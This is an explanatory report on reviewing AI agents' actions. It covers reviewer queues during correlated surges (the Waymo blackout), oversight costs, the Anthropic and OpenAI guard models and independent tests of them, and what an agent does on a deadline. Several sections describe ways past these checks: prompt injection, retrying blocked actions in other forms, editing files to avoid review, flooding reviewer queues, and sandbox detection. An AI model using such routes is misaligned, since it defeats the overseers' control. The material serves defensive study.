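The most dangerous assumption is that requests are independent. Suppose 200 agents together send a reviewer 30 requests an hour, and the average answer takes two minutes. Then the server that records who owns each branch goes down, so none of the agents can tell which branches they may delete, and all 200 ask the reviewer within a minute.

The reviewer needs three hours and 20 minutes to answer these agents, who wait about 100 minutes on average. Ordinary requests keep arriving at 30 an hour, so the backlog lasts for about six hours and 40 minutes. An operator who plans from the daily average of 38 requests an hour would not expect this backlog, because the formula gives a delay of less than three minutes at that rate.

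Large teams are not protected from sudden backlogs. The ten reviewers who receive 540 requests an hour can handle only 60 more. If a shared problem produces an extra hour's worth of requests, they need nine hours to clear it. A lone reviewer who receives 30 requests an hour and can handle 60 would clear an extra hour's worth in one hour. The larger team is efficient because it has little idle time, but that leaves it little time to clear a backlog.

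If a shared cause leads all 200 agents to ask the same question, one answer may settle it for all of them, provided the system detects that the questions are the same.

### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo's driverless taxis had this problem on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But sometimes a car asked a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to proceed. Waymo had added these checks as a precaution when its service was much smaller.

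Waymo (2026) later gave a timeline to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates driverless taxi services. Some signals were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above normal and the answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark junctions for answers, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

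Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and after over 96% of these, the car drove on by itself. The total includes stops for ordinary traffic, so it doesn't show how many cars were waiting for an answer. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, mistook the number of stops for the number of cars when it wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled.

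*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Seven incidents involved public transport, and one of them delayed a vehicle by 41 minutes. The agency believes the true number was higher, because its staff were too busy to report everything.

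People trying to report the stuck cars had to queue as well. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, most of it on hold. The calls averaged five minutes, but one dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted the company himself.

The backlog of confirmation requests explains only part of the disruption. A Waymo car was already blocking the road when the first firefighters reached the substation at 2:20 pm, more than two and a half hours before the surge in requests. Most reports to the city came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had stopped taking new passengers. Suspending the service didn't move the cars that were already stuck.

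### Why did the answers take so long?

Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time, according to its February 2026 letter to Senator Markey. If all 70 had worked only on San Francisco and each answer had taken ten seconds, they could have answered 420 requests a minute. They would have needed about two minutes to answer one question from each of the 829 cars, so a single round of questions is unlikely to have caused the backlog. But the cars met one dark signal after another, and the assistants also had to help cars in other cities.

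Another likely reason is that the cars settled fewer questions themselves. Waymo says in its letter that its cars normally settle the vast majority of their questions before anybody answers. But a car that asked for confirmation at a dark signal waited for the reply. Suppose cars usually settle 80 of every 100 questions alone, leaving 20 for the assistants. If they settle none during a blackout, the assistants have five times as much work even if the number of questions stays the same. An operator who plans staffing from the number of answers people normally give would underestimate how many assistants a blackout requires.

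Soon after the blackout, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculated in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that companies may be poor at sorting and assigning requests when they have too many, which could cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. In that case, the car at the back of the line can't move, even if its request is answered, until somebody has dealt with the car at the front.

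Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that some experts initially suspected the cars had lost their mobile connection. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* repeated this explanation in March 2026. In its filing to the commission, Waymo instead attributes the delays to the number of requests. The company hasn't published how many requests its assistants received or how long each answer took, so outsiders can't test these explanations.

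### Waymo's fix and its critics

Waymo's system now alerts staff when questions from cars about dark traffic signals suddenly increase, so that staff can act sooner. On the night of the blackout, almost an hour passed between the surge in questions and the suspension of service. Staff can also now tell the cars that a region has lost power. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo manager, said that cars with this information "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

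This replaces hundreds of identical questions with one decision, which makes sense when the cars are all unsure for the same reason. But one mistake could then affect every car in the region. By contrast, when a remote assistant wrongly told a Waymo car in Austin that a school bus had no active signals, only that car acted on the answer. A regional setting also can't show whether a police officer is directing traffic at a particular junction, so each car still has to recognise when its own situation is different.

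The fix covers power cuts, but the critics were mainly worried about other emergencies. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* that regulators should require proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wanted companies to have backup remote staff for large failures. Both thought companies should meet extra requirements once their fleets passed a certain size.

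Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, drew the opposite conclusion. He told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over by themselves and that less human interference would make them safer. His argument is strongest for situations that a car nearly always handles correctly on its own. If confirmation rarely changes what a car does at a dark signal, the delay may do more harm than the check prevents. Waymo has not published a comparison of its assistants' answers with what the cars would otherwise have done, which would show how often confirmation changes a car's action.

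At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo apologised and described a new system for prioritising problems. According to SFCTA, the company would not disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many vehicles each remote assistant supports, or when it would have more capacity. The Voice of San Francisco reported that Supervisor Bilal Mahmood compared the hold times of around 50 minutes with a new state law that gives companies 30 seconds to respond to certain emergency requests.

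When the commission asked in January about the stalled cars, Waymo at first withheld the number as a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo disclosed the figures three weeks later. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it was preparing rules on how quickly and reliably remote staff must respond. San Francisco asked both regulators to make companies write emergency plans, test them with local agencies and expand them as their fleets grow. The blackout figures come from Waymo and the city, not from an investigation by either regulator.

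### Which requests should a busy reviewer answer?

If a reviewer can't answer every request in time, agents have to ask fewer questions. The best ones to drop are those whose answers are worth least. An operator can do this by adding the same extra loss to every question, to represent the reviewer's time, and raising that loss until the queue is short enough.

Suppose agents receive 100 doubtful instructions an hour. Each is either clear or unsafe, and the probability that it is clear is spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Under Derner's loss matrix, the agents should ask whenever that probability is between 40% and about 95%, which produces 55 requests an hour. If one reviewer handles 60 requests an hour, an answer takes about 11 minutes on average.

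If each question has an extra loss of one point, the agents ask only between 60% and 89%. The reviewer gets about 29 requests an hour, and the average answer takes two minutes. Of the instructions they would have asked about, the agents now refuse 20 and execute five. The operator can raise the extra loss when the queue is long and lower it when the reviewer has time to spare. Waymo's regional setting has a similar effect, because it stops the cars from asking when answers are likely to be slowest.

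The order in which a reviewer answers requests also affects the total loss. Suppose request A loses 10 points for every minute of delay and takes five minutes to review, while request B loses 4 points a minute and takes one minute. Answering A first loses 74 points in total, because B waits six minutes for its answer. Answering B first loses 64. To minimise the total loss, the reviewer should divide each request's loss per minute by its review time and start with the highest result. Here A goes second, although it is more urgent, because its review takes five times as long.

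This calculation assumes that the requests don't affect each other. When a car blocks ten others or an ambulance, the calculation for its request should include their delay too. The system therefore needs to know where the cars are and what is behind them, which it can't work out from the text of each request.

Accuracy also limits how many requests a reviewer can handle. In Anthropic's experiment, testers who had seen 50 or more permission prompts caught only about 5% of the dangerous commands. A reviewer who answers 54 requests an hour reaches 50 prompts in less than an hour. An operator may need to set the limit well below the number of requests a reviewer has time to answer.

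An attacker may also flood the queue. Zhu and Wang describe using plausible requests to exhaust the reviewers or make them approve things carelessly, and they recommend limiting the rate of requests. If the operator sets a separate limit for each user or agent, an attacker can't use up the review time that other agents need.

### What does reviewing cost?

Human oversight reportedly made up 70–75% of the variable running costs of a bank's AI customer-service agent, while the language model's tokens made up 20–25%. Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, attributes this estimate to the consultancy McKinsey in *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece in The Business Times. Pan doesn't name the McKinsey publication or explain which costs it counted, so the figures are hard to check. They also describe only one kind of agent.

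If the figure is roughly right, halving the time people spend on oversight would reduce this agent's variable costs by 35–38%, while halving the price of tokens would reduce them by 10–13%. The bank could double the number of tokens the agent uses, for example by adding a second model to check its actions, and still save money if that halved the oversight time.

Short queues also cost money because reviewers are idle some of the time. Suppose a reviewer costs $40 an hour. With 54 requests an hour, each answer costs 74 cents and arrives in ten minutes on average. With 30 requests an hour, each answer costs $1.33 and arrives in two minutes. The operator pays an extra 59 cents per answer to save eight minutes, which is worthwhile if an hour of an agent's delay costs more than about $4.40.

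Preparing for a shared problem in this way is far more expensive. To answer 200 simultaneous requests within ten minutes, an operator would need 20 reviewers. If the agents normally send 30 requests an hour, each reviewer would answer one every 40 minutes, and each answer would cost nearly $27. Most operators would do better to find a way to answer all 200 agents at once, and to give each agent a default action to take if nobody answers by a deadline.

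## Can a second AI model review actions in place of a person?

A language model can answer an approval request in seconds, and an operator can run more copies of it when many agents ask at once. An automated reviewer is a guard model that decides these requests in place of a person. Anthropic released one in March 2026 as auto mode for its coding agent, Claude Code, and OpenAI followed in April with Auto-review for its coding agent, Codex. Both remove nearly all the waiting, but auto mode did badly in an independent test where it was unclear what the user had authorised.

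### How auto mode checks an action

Anthropic explains that auto mode sorts actions into three tiers. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file or searching text, run without review. Edits to files inside the project also run without review, because developers can see and undo them through version history. A guard model reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

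The guard works in two stages. It first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, under an instruction to err towards blocking. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the same model rereads the same material and reasons step by step before making the final decision.

Anthropic tested the guard on its employees' real work and on synthetic cases:

| Test | Error | Fast check alone | Both stages |
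|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An action is overreaching when the agent tries to help but goes further than the user authorised. The reasoning stage reverses about 95% of the fast check's false alarms, but also about one in nine of its correct blocks.

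Whether the second stage is worth using depends on how much harm a missed dangerous action does. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous. The second stage then prevents about 809 needless blocks and lets through about one more dangerous action. That is worthwhile unless a dangerous action does more than about 780 times as much harm as a needless block. If 100 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous, that threshold falls to about 77 times. A needless block usually means one more attempt, while deleting a customer database could be thousands of times worse, so an operator protecting such a database might prefer the fast check alone.

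The 17% miss rate is also uncertain. It would correspond to nine misses in 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic took the cases from sessions where an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out any dangerous action that nobody noticed.

### Why most misses concern consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the guard had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to the action. For example, it took a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. In other cases, it treated the user's earlier approval of a similar action as covering the new one.

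The guard model works from the same imprecise specification as the agent, which doesn't make clear whether the user authorised the action. Anthropic tried rewording the guard's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A better model might interpret the user's words more carefully, but sometimes only the user can say what they meant, and a guard that can only allow or block actions can't ask them.

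Anthropic also limits the guard's input to the user's messages and the agent's actions, leaving out the agent's explanations and the results of its tools. The agent therefore can't get a deletion approved by claiming that the user already agreed. The omission also protects the guard against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page.

Anthropic also tried adding the explanations and results, but the guard did worse on overreaching actions. Given only the actions, without the user's messages, the guard missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

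Without tool results, the guard can't trace where a detail came from. If an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the guard can't determine whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it. Anthropic has since given the guard selected facts, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved changes.

### Ten thousand actions in Codex

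Codex works inside a sandbox and needs approval to do anything outside it. With Auto-review switched on, a second Codex agent answers these requests. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustration based on OpenAI's own use:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
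| Denied, and the agent continued in a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Without Auto-review, all 720 requests would have gone to a person. If each answer took five minutes, the agents would have waited 60 hours in total. With Auto-review, only three requests reach a person, and the wait is 15 minutes.

The automated reviews also take time. Trębacz and colleagues don't report how much, but in *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model used to approve commands typically took just over three seconds per review. At that speed, 720 reviews would add about 40 minutes, bringing the total to just under an hour.

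Review can still be expensive compared with the work it checks. Wu and colleagues estimated that auto mode's guard cost up to 5.5 cents per task, while the agent itself cost about a third of a cent. They chose a cheap agent, and their estimate doesn't include the savings from reusing text the guard has already processed.

OpenAI's real traffic contained too few dangerous actions to measure how many the reviewer catches, so Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic ones. The reviewer denied 90.3% of overreaching actions. It also denied 99.3% of prompt injection attacks that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. That rate drops to 90.2% when deletions and data tampering are included, although Trębacz and colleagues say most of the extra misses weren't serious. On the hard version of a third test, the reviewer would have denied at least one action in 96.1% of the dangerous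 runs.

If the 90.3% held in ordinary use and all seven denials in the illustration were correct, the reviewer would have let through fewer than one dangerous request among the 713. But synthetic cases may be easier to recognise than an agent's real mistakes.

The reviewer described in OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, reads more than Anthropic's guard does. It receives the agent's visible messages and tool results, and it can look things up without changing anything, so it could check who owns a branch before approving a deletion. However, this wider access also lets a misleading explanation or a hidden instruction reach it.

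Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security. Testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands, and it never examines what happens inside the sandbox. An agent hiding its intentions could do damage there or make a request that looked harmless.

### What happens after a denial

When auto-review denies an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach, much as in auto mode. At OpenAI, Codex found an acceptable alternative after more than half of these denials.

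But a blocked agent can try the same action again in another form. Suppose each attempt at a dangerous action has a 17% chance of getting past the guard, independently of the others. An agent that tries up to three times has a 1 − 0.83³ chance of succeeding, or about 43%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a guard that blocks one command will probably block a close copy, but a system still needs a limit on retries.

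Auto mode returns to asking the user after three consecutive denials or 20 in a session. If there is no user to ask, the session ends. Codex interrupts the agent after three consecutive denials or 10 in the last 50 reviews.

The two limits in auto mode detect different problems. If the guard wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions at random, the chance that it blocks any three given harmless actions is about 1 in 16 million. Three denials in a row therefore suggest that the agent is repeating itself or that the guard has misunderstood something about the project. Twenty mistaken denials would take about 5,000 harmless actions on average, so a very long session could reach that limit even if nothing was wrong.

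Codex distinguishes a denial from a review that timed out, and tells the agent that a timeout doesn't prove the action is unsafe. After a denial, the user can approve one retry of exactly the same action. The reviewer considers that approval but can still deny the retry if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

OpenAI monitors for agents that try to trick the reviewer. Neither company has said how often agents pursue the same outcome another way after a denial.

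### Tests that Anthropic arranged

Anthropic spent two weeks working with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, on synthetic attacks against auto mode. Apollo shared some attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic strengthened the guard against them. Apollo then tested the guard again, including on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The guard's overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Among the unseen attacks, the guard caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

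Anthropic also commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection against both products. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, using attacks developed against an older Claude model. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded:

| Models | No reviewer or permission checks | Automated reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Three Claude models | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

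Even without auto mode, the Claude models resisted almost every attack, so this test can't measure how much protection auto mode adds. Auto-review made a larger difference, stopping more than two-thirds of the attacks that succeeded without it. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

Zero successes in 72 scenarios is also consistent with a true success rate of up to about 4% on similar scenarios. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that an outside researcher has since got a different attack past auto mode in a small number of trials. Each step of that attack looked reasonable by itself, so a guard that judges one action at a time could approve them all.

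### What independent researchers found

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests they had written so that the user's goal was clear but the target, the reach or the risk was not. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of those that went beyond what the user had authorised.

One reason is that the guard never reviewed 93 of the 253 actions, because they were edits to files inside the project. When an agent couldn't find the command-line tool it expected, it often achieved the same effect by editing the system's files directly, so an agent can avoid review without trying to.

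Even among the 160 actions that the guard did review, it blocked 29.7% of the unauthorised ones and 31.9% of the authorised ones. Blocking 30% of actions at random would have worked about as well.

Ji and colleagues say that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they chose unusually ambiguous requests. They tested the version of the guard available in April 2026, which Anthropic has since changed. But the test suggests that an automated reviewer can recognise danger well and still be little help when the authorisation is unclear.

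In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how many unnecessary actions auto mode would allow. For each of 97 ordinary tasks, such as updating a rent payment, they had systems decide whether to allow actions that the task did not need. They weighted each action by its potential harm, from 1 for a reversible read to 27 for an irreversible action affecting money or other people. A guard that allowed one action of weight 27 and blocked 27 actions of weight 1 would score 50%.

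They compared auto mode with four research systems, all using Claude Sonnet 5 to make decisions:

| System | Unnecessary actions allowed, weighted by harm | Legitimate actions refused | Drop in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 5.4% | 11.3 points |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 32.3% | 21.6 points |
| Progent | 10.3% | 13.3% | None |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 29.4% | 35.1 points |
| Auto mode | 30.1% | 1.3–2.5% | 3.4 points |

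Auto mode rarely interfered with the agent's work, but it allowed about three times as much unnecessary access as the other systems. It did only a little better than a simple list of the tools each task required, which scored 35.5%. The comparison isn't exact because Sharma and colleagues scored auto mode on a smaller set, which left out cases where the agent didn't propose the action under test.

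The researchers also found that auto mode allowed every action they requested in the user's message. Auto mode is designed to treat the user's messages as the source of authority, so it offers little protection when a user authorises something by mistake.

### Reading a command or running it first

Auto mode and Auto-review decide before an action runs, so they have to predict its effects. This can be hard even for a familiar command. Wu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a program. The usual command follows instructions stored in the project, so the same command deletes only the build files in one project but also deletes the source code and its history in another.

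To test this, the researchers built 102 pairs of tasks. The request and the command were the same in each pair, but in one version the tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Auto mode blocked the command in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks and 3.9% of the harmless ones, so it didn't distinguish between them.

The researchers' own system, Caper, runs the command in a sandbox without network access and gives a reviewer a short report of what changed. If the reviewer approves, the system keeps the changes. Otherwise it restores the earlier state and tells the agent why. Caper blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and blocked only 1.0% of the harmless ones. Without the report, the same model blocked 61.8% of the harmless commands. The report therefore made the reviewer more accurate, whereas being more cautious without it mostly led the reviewer to block harmless commands.

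Across 682 more varied tasks, harm occurred in 19.7% with no reviewer, 14.8% with auto mode and 6.7% with Caper. These figures probably don't reflect how auto mode performs for most customers, because Wu and colleagues ran its guard on GPT-5.6 Luna instead of Anthropic's own model. They also built Caper and the paired test. They made a fairer comparison inside Claude Code, where they kept the same agent and reviewing model but replaced auto mode's guard with Caper's reviewer, which reduced harm from 14.8% to 10.0%.

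Caper works best when the system can undo everything the command does. For example, Caper could rehearse deleting branches on the user's own machine. If the branches are on a shared server, the sandbox can only record that the command tried to connect. A malicious tool might also detect the sandbox and do nothing harmful until it runs outside it.

### Do the agent and the reviewer make the same mistakes?

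A second model helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose an agent told to delete "old branches" wrongly includes those on the server. A reviewer model from the same company, trained in a similar way, may make the same mistake and approve the deletion. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) notes that language models used as judges can also favour outputs like their own.

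If the agent proposes a dangerous action in 2% of its tasks and the reviewer independently misses 17% of those actions, a dangerous action gets past the reviewer in about 0.3% of tasks. But if the reviewer shares the agent's misunderstanding in half of the dangerous cases and misses all of those, its overall miss rate rises to 58.5%, and a dangerous action gets past it in about 1.2% of tasks.

Anthropic's 17% includes some shared mistakes, because the 52 actions came from its own agent. OpenAI's 90.3% comes from synthetic cases, so it is weaker evidence about mistakes that Codex and its reviewer would share. Neither figure includes mistakes that the agent, the reviewer and the people checking all failed to notice. Anthropic's guard judges actions without seeing the agent's explanations, which should reduce shared mistakes. An operator could also use a reviewer from a different company, but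 none of these studies measured how much that helps.

### From an option to the default

Companies adopted automated review quickly despite these weaknesses. In March 2026, auto mode was available only on Anthropic's Team plans, and an administrator had to approve it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026). On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans. In October, the company announced that auto mode would become the default in most other Claude apps on those plans.

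In April, most of OpenAI's own use of the Codex desktop app was with Auto-review. Users or their organisations still choose whether to turn it on. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found four layers of permission checks in Codex, two of which were becoming more like Claude Code's.

Automated review is easiest to justify when the alternative is no review. Many users switch off permission prompts, and in Anthropic's experiment, testers who did see the prompts caught far fewer dangerous commands than auto mode did. But the independent tests were less favourable to auto mode than Anthropic's own. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

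Anthropic has also added a category of actions, such as sending company secrets to an outside service, that the guard should never approve in auto mode, even if the user asks. To do one of these, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The guard then doesn't have to decide whether the user consented, which was the cause of most of the misses that Anthropic examined. But a model still has to identify these actions, so an operator who needs a firm guarantee should enforce the ban with a sandbox or ordinary code.

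## What should an agent do when the answer may come too late?

An automated reviewer can answer in seconds, but only a person can answer some questions, such as which branches the user meant to delete. That person may be asleep or busy with another request, so the operator needs to estimate how likely an answer is to arrive in time and decide what the agent should do if it doesn't.

### The chance of an answer before the deadline

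Suppose a reviewer takes m minutes to answer on average, and response times follow an exponential distribution, in which short waits are common and long ones are rare. The chance a that an answer arrives within T minutes is then:

a = 1 − e^(−T/m)

If the deadline is two minutes and the average response takes four, the chance of getting an answer in time is 39%. If the average response takes 30 seconds, the chance is 98%. A reviewer whose average response time equals the deadline still misses it 37% of the time.

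The agent needs the answer early enough to act on it before the task's deadline. If the server closes for maintenance at 6:00 and the deletion takes ten minutes, an approval at 5:55 is too late.

The expected loss from asking has three parts:

a × (loss with an answer) + (1 − a) × (loss from the deadline default) + w × m × a

Here w is the loss per minute of waiting, and m × a is the agent's average wait in minutes, since it stops waiting when the answer or the deadline arrives, whichever comes first. If answers take four minutes on average and the deadline is two minutes away, the agent waits about 1.6 minutes on average.

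Take the robot from Derner's loss matrix, with an instruction that is 90% likely to be clear and 10% likely to be unsafe. The expected loss is 2 for executing at once, 3.6 for refusing at once and 1.1 for asking if an answer arrives. With a two-minute deadline and no loss from the wait itself, the expected losses from asking are:

| Average response | Chance of an answer in time | Refuse if nobody answers | Execute if nobody answers |
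|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 98% | 1.15 | 1.12 |
| 2 minutes | 63% | 2.02 | 1.43 |
| 4 minutes | 39% | 2.62 | 1.65 |

If the robot refuses when nobody answers, asking is better than executing immediately only when the average response takes less than about two minutes. Executing after the deadline has a lower expected loss than refusing in every row because 90% is above 5/6, the robot's threshold for executing when it can't ask. Below 5/6, refusing is the better default.

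An operator may still want the robot to refuse. The 90% may be an overestimate, and if the robot acts whenever the reviewer doesn't answer, an attacker can get an action through by keeping the reviewer busy. Acting without an answer is easier to defend when the worst outcome is small or somebody can reverse it.

Asking can still be worthwhile when the reviewer is slow. If the only alternative is to take the deadline default immediately, the chance a of getting an answer in time cancels out of the comparison, and asking is better whenever an answer would reduce the expected loss by more than w × m, the loss per minute of waiting times the average response time. For the robot that refuses by default, an answer reduces the loss by 2.5, so with a four-minute average it should ask if each minute of waiting loses less than about 0.6. This holds whether the deadline is two minutes or two hours,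 because with an exponential distribution every extra minute of waiting has the same chance of bringing an answer.

Real response times often have a different pattern. If a user is equally likely to answer in ten seconds or in an hour, the average is about 30 minutes. The formula then gives a 6% chance of an answer within two minutes, but the true chance is 50%. After 11 seconds of silence, the agent also knows that no answer will come within the two minutes. An operator should therefore count how many past requests users answered in time, separately for different times of day and kinds of request.

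Passing an unanswered request to a second reviewer may help less than it seems. Suppose two reviewers each take four minutes on average and the deadline is two minutes. If the system moves the request from the first reviewer to the second after one minute, the chance of an answer in time is 39%, the same as if it had left the request with the first. If both can answer during the second minute, the chance rises to 53%. If the system asks both from the start, it is 63%. When deadlines are short, it is therefore better to ask several people at once, although this takes up more of their time.

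### Making use of the wait

An operator can design the system so that a late answer does less harm. The table applies five designs to the old branches.

| Design | What the agent does | Works if | Fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold in a reversible state | Leaves the branches on the server | Nothing gets worse during the wait | Other work depends on the deletion |
| Prepare while waiting | Backs up the branches | The preparation affects nobody else | The preparation itself needs permission |
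| Act now, undo later | Moves the branches to an archive for 30 days | Somebody notices mistakes in time | The effects spread beyond the archive |
| Use a narrower permission | Deletes only the user's own merged branches | That part is useful by itself | A half-finished job is worse than none |
| Apply a deadline default | Reports at 6 pm that the branches are still there | The default suits that type of action | Delay does more harm than the action could |

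Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers who build agents on the company's platform, describes approval steps that can wait for months without keeping an agent running. In one of its expense-claim examples, the system sends a reminder after four hours and contacts a manager after 24. In another, the system stops waiting after seven days and ends with an error, so the claim goes unpaid if nobody responds in time. AWS warns that without a time limit, agents may stall indefinitely when reviewers are away, and recommends monitoring the number of requests waiting for approval.

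An agent can shorten the delay by preparing while it waits for an answer. If a backup takes 15 minutes and an answer takes 20, running the backup during the wait lets the agent act after 20 minutes instead of 35. But if the reviewer rejects three requests in ten, the agent wastes three backups in ten. The operator must specify which steps count as preparation, since Khan found that agent frameworks can let consequential actions run during a pause.

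An undo period is only useful if somebody catches the mistakes in time. Suppose an action is 90% likely to be allowed, a reversed mistake has a loss of 2, and an unnoticed one has a loss of 20. If people catch a share v of the mistakes in time, the expected loss is 0.1 × (20 − 18v). When v is above one half, this is lower than the expected loss of 1.1 from asking a reviewer who answers promptly. If people catch only 13.6%, the rate at which testers rejected dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, the expected loss is about 1.8, not much better than the 2 for acting with no undo period.

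The recovery period also has to be long enough for someone to notice the loss. If a colleague opens a branch only every six weeks, an archive that empties after 30 days may delete it before they notice it's missing. Some effects can't be undone at all, such as when an agent emails a password to the wrong person and that person reads it.

For robots, the evidence on undoing actions comes from simulation. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested a supervising program that can interrupt a robot, return it to an earlier state or hand control to a person. Over 1,000 randomised trials, recovery succeeded 90.7% of the time. When conditions changed during a task, the program reduced the rate of unsafe continuation from 100% to 22.2%. While actions were running, its detection rate was 61.3%, compared with 0% for the other systems tested. A simulator can also reverse damage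 that a real robot can't, such as a glass broken in a fall.

A narrower permission lets the agent finish the part of a task that is not in doubt. If eight of twelve old branches are the user's own and already merged, the agent can delete those and ask about the other four. The permission should have a limit and an expiry time, such as ten branches before midnight. An operator can also give this kind of permission in advance for emergency actions.

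What an agent does when nobody answers by the deadline should depend on the type of action. Refusing is a good default for deleting a branch but a bad one for cancelling a leaked password, because an attacker may use the password while the agent waits. For each type of action, the operator can ask whether a needless delay or a mistaken action would do more harm. If neither is acceptable, the operator needs a reviewer who is always available.

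### Settling unclear rules in advance

The most reliable way to avoid a late answer is to settle the question before an agent has to ask it. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) studied how to do this with methods borrowed from law. They had five language models judge whether real chatbot conversations followed each of 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published in 2023 to guide its Claude models. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of those rules, including one to show a desire "solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of conversations.

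Courts reduce such disagreement by following agreed methods of interpretation, such as sticking closely to a law's words or looking to its purpose. He and colleagues gave the models 12 instructions of this kind and tested them on the five most disputed rules. Without an instruction, all five models tended to read rules broadly, and disagreement was at or near its highest. Which instructions helped depended on the rule.

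The researchers also rewrote rules, as a government agency might clarify a vague law. One language model judged conversations under each of the 12 instructions, giving 12 interpretations of the same rule. A smaller model proposed new wordings, and the researchers looked for the ones that produced the least disagreement, measured by entropy. They then tested these on 5,000 other conversations. The table shows three of the five rules.

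| Original rule | Revised rule | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, property and similar rights | Do not infringe anyone's privacy, property or similar rights | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone torture, slavery or cruelty | 0.265 | 0.027 |

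The entropy would be about 0.413 if one of the 12 interpretations differed from the rest in every conversation, and 0.033 if this happened in about 8% of conversations.

Seven people compared the old and new wordings, and most found no substantial change in meaning for the versions in the table. But an answer that never mentions torture follows the revised rule and arguably breaks the original, so some of the agreement may come from rules that require less of the chatbot. The researchers say their method doesn't guarantee that a revised rule matches its author's intention. They also rewrote rules one at a time and tested them on conversations, so the results don't show how well the method would work for a set of rules that govern an agent's actions.

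An operator can still copy the procedure by collecting the questions that agents asked last month, having several people apply the rule to each case separately, and rewriting the rule wherever they disagree. For example, "old" might become "merged, with no changes for 90 days". The operator should then try the new wording on fresh cases and have the rule's owner confirm that it still matches their intent. If this takes four hours and each question takes a reviewer five minutes, the operator recovers the time once the new wording has prevented 48 questions, or sooner if the agents' waiting time also counts.

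### When one approval becomes a general rule

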